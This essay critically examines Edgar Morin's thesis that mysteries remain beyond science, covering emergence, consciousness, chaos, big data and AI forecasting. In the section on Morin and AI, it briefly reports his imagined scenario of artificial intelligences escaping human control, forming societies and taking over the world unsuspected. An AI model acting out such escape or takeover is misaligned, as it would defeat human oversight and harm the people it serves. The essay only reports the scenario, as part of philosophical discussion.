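A wing too small for flight can also be useful. Kenneth Dial reported in 2003 that young chukar partridges flap their half-grown wings while running up steep slopes, which presses their feet against the ground and improves their grip. Birds whose feathers he had trimmed couldn't climb slopes as steep. It is less clear whether dinosaurs did this. Alexander Dececchi and colleagues calculated in 2016 that it would not have worked for most feathered dinosaurs, though it might have for small species with large wings, such as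 *Microraptor*. Biologists still disagree about how flight began, but none of their main theories requires a desire to fly.

Such a desire would also need some way to produce the right mutations. In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether need produces mutations, using bacteria and a virus that kills them. They grew many separate cultures and exposed each one to the virus. If the virus had caused the bacteria to become resistant, every culture should have had roughly the same number of survivors. Instead, most had few or none, and a few had a great many. The resistant bacteria in those cultures must have come from mutations that happened before exposure to the virus.

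Biologists could accept a more modest version of Morin's idea, in which what animals try to do affects which mutations are useful to them. If a small dinosaur kept leaping at insects or scrambling into trees, slightly better wings would have helped it more than they would have helped a dinosaur that stayed on the ground. Selection could then improve wings over generations even if the animals wanted only to catch insects. The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896 that behaviour can guide evolution in this way.

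Morin's view of novelty is better supported. According to Morelli, Morin quotes the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who held that creation is radically new and that what came before does not fully determine it. An experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 shows how far this is true. He grew twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in a liquid containing citrate, which the species normally can't eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to eat it. Zachary Blount then restarted evolution from frozen samples, and the ability reappeared only in those from about generation 20,000 onwards, so earlier mutations had apparently made it more likely.

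All twelve populations of bacteria would have benefited from the extra food, and nobody could have predicted which would evolve the ability to use it. The ability was new and depended on accidents of history, but the researchers could still explain it afterwards. They found that the bacteria had copied a stretch of DNA in a way that switched on a gene they already had. Morin is right that evolution produces abilities nobody could have foreseen, but he is wrong if he thinks this puts them beyond explanation. He relies for that idea on the painter Paul Klee, whom he quotes as saying that creativity remains an "unspeakable mystery" in the last analysis (p. 150), but the quotation contains no argument for this.

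### Brain and mind

Culture is an important part of Morin's reason for not reducing the mind to the brain. In the 2005 lecture he says that the mind emerges from the relation between brain and culture. Reductionists miss this because they try to explain everything by neurons, and spiritualists miss it because they treat the brain like a television that merely picks up a mind from elsewhere.

Morin is surely right that nobody could explain why a Parisian thinks in French by studying her brain alone. But a reductionist can also include her parents' brains, her school and her books, so culture makes the explanation much longer but not impossible.

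Consciousness is more difficult. Chalmers thinks it is the one clear case of strong emergence, and that a being who knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce everything else, including biology. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew everything physical about the brain still couldn't deduce what it is like to see red. Critics reply that when she finally sees red, she learns a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. Chalmers also argues that it seems coherent to imagine a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious. Critics reply that people can imagine impossible things, just as someone who knows no chemistry can imagine water without hydrogen.

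If Chalmers is right, Morin has found the strong emergence he needs, but only in consciousness, not in water, wings or living cells. Even then, the mystery of consciousness may not be permanent. Chalmers expects that fundamental laws connect brain states with states of consciousness, and researchers might one day discover them. Morin's argument that the mind is emergent and therefore irreducible does not rule this out.

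The British philosopher Colin McGinn did offer a reason to think a mystery could be permanent, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He thinks some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but argues that human beings can't form the concept of this property, just as a rat can't form the concept of an electron. He calls this limit cognitive closure. In his view, we can't find the property through introspection, which reveals our experiences but not how the brain produces them, or by examining the brain, where even the best instruments show only matter arranged in space. He argues that we can't infer it either, as physicists inferred atoms, because we infer only what we need to explain our observations, and physical concepts are enough to explain physical observations of the brain.

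McGinn's argument is much more precise than anything Morin says about the mind, because McGinn names one question and says exactly what stops us from answering it. His last step is the weakest, since neuroscientists don't have to explain their observations of the brain in isolation. They can also ask people what they are experiencing, and look for concepts that explain both together. McGinn can reply that they might look for ever without finding any, but he hasn't shown that they must fail. Daniel Dennett also objected that a monkey can't understand a question about electrons, whereas we understand the question about consciousness. That is encouraging but not decisive, since people can understand a question without being able to understand its answer.

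McGinn's closure also applies only to minds like ours. Morin turns to post-humanity in the chapter after "The brain and the mind". If post-humans had a different kind of brain, they might be able to form the concept that McGinn thinks we can't.

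## Could enough data and computing power master reality?

A believer in scientism could accept much of what Morin says about human knowledge and still expect that enough data and computing power would let someone master reality, since machines might solve mysteries that human brains cannot. Mastery can mean predicting, explaining or controlling things, and a method may achieve one of these without the others.

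### From Laplace to "The End of Theory"

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave this hope its classic form in 1814. He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could do all the calculations. It would be certain of everything, future as well as past. In his 2005 lecture, Morin uses this intelligence, now called Laplace's demon, to illustrate the universal determinism that he thinks led classical science to reject complexity. But Laplace wrote that the human mind would always remain infinitely far from such an intelligence. He introduced it in an essay on probability, which we need because we don't know everything.

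In some ways Chris Anderson, then editor of the American technology magazine *Wired*, went further than Laplace. He argued in his 2008 article "The End of Theory" that scientists with petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) could stop looking for models, because correlation was enough. He cited Google, whose software translated between languages by matching texts statistically, though nobody had taught it grammar. He also cited the biologist Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from seawater and found signs of thousands of unknown species without seeing any of them. In a set of slides, Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin, lists Anderson's remark among the "apologias" for AI, shortly before a slide on spurious correlations.

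A careful defender of the claim can use known laws where they work and patterns learned from data where those laws don't. She needn't know the position of every atom. She claims only that for any question worth answering, some attainable amount of data and computing power would answer it.

### Post-humanity and the engines of the future

In his book, Morin responds more to the hope of controlling reality than to the hope of knowing it. According to da Silva, Morin writes that science, technology and the economy together drive the future and produce both our problems and their solutions. They are already leading towards catastrophe by destroying biodiversity. If we use them well, they could also bring better days and a new humanism that recognises our place in the environment. If we keep producing and consuming like predators, da Silva says, we can expect post-humanity instead.

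Nobody controls how people use knowledge, so a civilisation could know a great deal and still ruin its environment. This lack of control doesn't limit what anyone could know. In 2005 Morin named four engines, adding the search for profit, and said that all four were running without control. He explained this by what he calls the ecology of action, the principle that once an action enters an environment, it escapes the intentions of the person who began it and may even defeat them. President Chirac, for example, dissolved the French parliament to secure a majority, but the voters gave it to the socialists. Egypt built the Aswan dam to regulate the Nile and generate electricity, but the dam held back silt that had fertilised the valley, and farmers left for overcrowded cities.

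The dam is a weak example of a limit to prediction, because engineers already knew that reservoirs trap silt. A computer model of the whole valley, including its farms, might have helped the planners. Chirac's mistake is more interesting because the voters were reacting to his decision. A published forecast can also change what people do, and turn out false as a result. But the American social scientist Herbert Simon proved in 1954 that a pollster who knew how voters would react to any published figure could find one that would come true, as long as small changes in the figure caused only small changes in the vote.

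### Trivial machines

Morin's more direct reply to Laplace, in da Silva's paraphrase, is that we are not "trivial machines", completely predictable and automatic. Morin took the term from Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born pioneer of cybernetics. A trivial machine, such as a doorbell, always gives the same output for the same input. The output of a non-trivial machine also depends on its internal state, which its earlier operations have changed. For example, the same pull on a lamp's cord turns the lamp on or off depending on whether it was already on.

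Such machines quickly become hard to work out from outside as the number of hidden states grows. Suppose a machine has two buttons, two lights and *n* hidden states. For each button and each state, its design determines which light comes on and which state follows, so there are (2*n*)²ⁿ possible designs. That gives 4 designs for one state and 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, for ten. Many of these behave alike, but an observer who can only press buttons still has a great many to rule out.

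But each of these machines is deterministic, and anyone who opens it and reads the design can predict everything it will do. Human beings could be non-trivial machines and still be fully predictable to Laplace's demon. The distinction between trivial and non-trivial machines doesn't separate people from computers either. In 2005 Morin called artificial machines trivial, but by von Foerster's definition any computer that uses its memory is non-trivial, since its response to a keystroke depends on what it has done before.

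Morin makes a better argument in the same lecture when he says that nobody can programme science in advance because discoveries are unexpected. The philosopher Karl Popper had turned this idea into a proof. If we could work out today what physicists will discover in 2050, we would have made the discovery today. So no society can predict in detail how its own knowledge will grow, or predict events that depend on that growth, and a machine would have the same difficulty with its own discoveries. A more powerful machine could perhaps predict the first machine's discoveries from outside, but it would have the same difficulty with its own. This rules out complete prediction by anything that is still learning, but it doesn't make any particular discovery unknowable.

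### Morin on computation and AI

Schurmans and Luengo Gonzales report that in *La Méthode* Morin describes even single cells as computing devices, which turn information into strategies for action. He defines computing as general problem-solving that involves some kind of knowledge, so the word applies to living things as well as computers. The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, compares the amount of food around it with the amount a few seconds earlier and changes direction less often when the amount is rising, so it gradually moves towards food. In Morin's terms, its computing is egocentric because it serves the cell's own survival and reproduction.

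Morin holds that thinking is more than computing. In the third volume he uses "cogitation" for human thought, which depends on computation but also works with language and ideas and can reflect on itself. This distinction does not show that a machine couldn't think. If human thought emerged from the computations of living cells, something similar might emerge from a machine's computations.

Morin was open to much of this in *L'Identité humaine* (2001), the fifth volume of *La Méthode*. In a passage reproduced by Cahier de Prépa, a website for French preparatory classes, he expects computers to surpass brains more and more in calculating power, but says they will differ radically from the human mind as long as they are not sentient. He imagines computers as valuable collaborators with whom people could debate, but also imagines artificial intelligences escaping our control, forming societies,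 dividing up tasks and taking over the world. Without our suspecting it, they might even use human qualities that they themselves lacked. He uses *posthumanité* there for the computer scientist Bill Joy's scenario, in which artificial intelligences replace humanity. People now debate with computers, but Morin's test was whether computers can feel, and more computing power doesn't settle that.

Morin's later remarks are more general. In April 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, he said in CNRS News' *Uncertainty is Intrinsic to the Human Condition* (2020) that our civilisation has taught us to need certainties about the future that are "often illusory". He mocked precise predictions about 2025 and called unbridled, profit-driven technical and economic development toxic. In February 2024, Morin (2024) wrote in the Italian newspaper *La Repubblica* that everything that once seemed impossible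 had become possible, for worse as well as for better, and called for a "regenerated" humanism. These remarks show his distrust of uncontrolled technical progress, but in them he does not pass judgement on AI or on transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology.

### Restricted and general complexity

In 2005 Morin gave only partial credit to scientists who use computers to study complex systems. He called their approach restricted complexity and associated it with the Santa Fe Institute, founded in New Mexico in 1984. Researchers there modelled systems with very many interactions and feedbacks, and looked for the laws governing them. Morin thought this had produced important advances in modelling and had encouraged disciplines to work together. But he objected that the researchers still assumed, as classical science had, that truth consists of laws. He compared complexity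 in their work to a wagon hitched behind a locomotive that produces laws.

Morin wanted general complexity, which applies to every system and requires us to rethink what knowledge is. Someone who adopts it goes back and forth between the parts and the whole, keeps things distinct while connecting them, and includes the observer in what she studies. It offers principles but no automatic procedure. He said supporters of restricted complexity dismiss it as "pure chattering".

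A modeller who studies an epidemic using restricted complexity represents people as points in a network, estimates how easily the infection passes between them and simulates its spread. Using general complexity, she would also ask who counted the cases, what the counting missed, and how people will behave when they hear her forecast. These are good questions, but she can often put the answers into the model, as epidemiologists do when they model how people reduce their contacts when deaths rise.

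So restricted complexity can cover much of what Morin assigns to general complexity, but not all of it, because a modeller must always make some of the choices about what to count and what to leave out. The same is true of even the simplest measurement. This shows that someone always has to interpret data, which is a fair criticism of Anderson, but it doesn't show that any question about epidemics is unanswerable.

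### Chaos and prediction

Mathematicians also have exact results about what data can't do. One example uses a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops any whole part, and repeats. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. The rule is deterministic and requires almost no computing power. But after eight steps, the sequence that began at 0.3 is at 0.8, while one that began at 0.301 is at 0.056. Every step doubles the error, so an error of one thousandth grows to cover the whole range in about ten steps.

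In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every *T* days, making the starting error *k* times smaller extends the forecast by *T* × log₂*k* days. With a doubling time of two days, a thousandfold better measurement extends the forecast by about ten doublings, or 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only 20 more.

The atmosphere may be even harder to predict. Edward Lorenz, the American meteorologist who found chaos in simplified weather equations, argued in 1969 that errors grow faster in small eddies than in large storms, so each improvement in detail extends the forecast by less than the one before. If successive improvements added eight days, then four, two, one and so on, they would never add more than sixteen in total. Lorenz estimated that even the largest weather patterns become unpredictable after two or three weeks.

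Scientists disagree about what this implies for determinism. Ilya Prigogine, a Belgian chemist and Nobel laureate whom Morin discusses in the book, argued that chaos requires scientists to restate the laws of nature in terms of probabilities and give up determinism. The Belgian physicist Jean Bricmont replied in 1995 that Prigogine had confused how the world works with what we can know about it. A clock in a locked drawer is unpredictable to someone who can't see it, but it is as deterministic as any other clock.

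Bricmont is right about chaos, and Morin largely agreed in 2005, when he said that chaos preserves determinism "in principle" but makes it inoperative, because nobody can know the initial state completely. But Morin also wanted to replace the principle of universal determinism with one that relates order, disorder and organisation. Chaos doesn't justify this, since the doubling rule contains no disorder. He would need an argument from quantum physics, where physicists still disagree about determinism.

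Chaos prevents us from predicting the weather far in advance, but it doesn't make future weather unknowable. Nobody can say today whether it will rain in Paris on this date next year, but anyone there on the day will find out, and meteorologists will be able to explain any rain.

Chaos can even make control easier, because small pushes have large effects. In the early 1980s, NASA's flight controllers redirected an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, toward a comet using small amounts of fuel and several passes by the Moon. They checked and corrected its course along the way, and it reached the comet in 1985. Morin recommends something similar for action in general. He told CNRS Le journal that every decision is a bet, and that we should control it with a strategy we adjust as new information arrives.

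### Patterns without meaning

The mathematicians Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo answered Anderson directly in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2017). They proved that any large enough data set must contain regularities that are due only to its size and unrelated to what the data describe.

A small example shows how this can happen. If each of the numbers from 1 to 9 is coloured red or blue, all 512 possible colourings contain three equally spaced numbers of the same colour. With only eight numbers, the pattern can be avoided by colouring 1, 2, 5 and 6 red and 3, 4, 7 and 8 blue. Adding 9 to that colouring completes 1, 5, 9 if it is red and 7, 8, 9 if it is blue. Someone who found such a pattern in real data might look for its cause, although no colouring could have avoided it.

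Longer patterns of this kind need far more data. It takes 1,132 numbers to guarantee six equally spaced numbers of one colour. In practice, coincidences that are merely likely are a bigger problem for researchers than guaranteed ones. A thousand unrelated variables form 499,500 pairs, and if a test wrongly flags one unrelated pair in a thousand as a real correlation, it will produce about 500 false correlations. Ten thousand variables will produce about 50,000.

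Researchers can expose most of these false correlations by repeating the test on new data, since only about one in a thousand should pass again. Google learned this from Flu Trends, a service it launched in 2008, the year of Anderson's article. Its engineers looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 records of flu-like illness. They had to discard terms about high-school basketball, whose season, like flu's, is in winter. David Lazer and colleagues reported in 2014 that, on new data, the service had overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks.

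Calude and Longo's theorem therefore refutes the idea that a correlation is enough by itself, but not the more careful claim that allows for testing correlations on new data. Controlling events also requires theory. A falling barometer reliably predicts storms in any number of fresh data sets, but pushing the needle up won't prevent one. Knowing this requires knowing what causes what, which people usually learn by experiment or from a theory they have already tested. The theorem supports Morin's argument by showing how more data can lead to more error, but it doesn't establish a mystery.

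### Evidence from AI

Weather forecasting is a good test because it involves both chaos and vast amounts of data. For decades, better measurements and faster computers have let forecasters predict the weather about one day further ahead every ten years. If errors double every two days, gaining a day is equivalent to cutting the starting error by about 30 per cent. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their AI model GraphCast had outperformed the leading conventional system on about 90 per cent of the measures they compared, in forecasts of up to ten days. This partly supports Anderson, since GraphCast learned from records of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, but meteorologists had used those equations to reconstruct the records. The result shows that forecasters had not reached the limit of prediction, but it doesn't show that no limit exists.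 It also doesn't count against Morin, whose thesis doesn't depend on next week's weather being unpredictable.

The search for new materials seems closer to Morin's idea that knowledge uncovers new ignorance. In 2023 Amil Merchant and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, used AI to predict about 380,000 new stable crystals, of which other laboratories had independently made 736. Computers can evidently produce hypotheses much faster than anyone can test them. This is a problem for anyone relying on computing power alone, because a computer can propose a hundred drugs in an afternoon, but patients still take months to respond to one. However, a backlog of untested hypotheses isn't evidence of a permanent mystery, because scientists already have some idea how to test them.

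AI models are a better example for Morin. Engineers can read every number in a neural network and every step of its calculations, which puts them almost in the position of Laplace's demon. With enough data and computing power, they can predict what the network will do by running it under the same conditions, yet nobody can fully explain how a large language model arrives at its answers. Morin would recognise this as an unknown within the known. But nobody has shown that a full explanation is impossible, and researchers have worked out how some very small networks operate. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied one that had learned to add numbers as we add hours on a clock, starting again from zero after reaching a maximum. They found that it turned the numbers into rotations around a circle, a method nobody had taught it.
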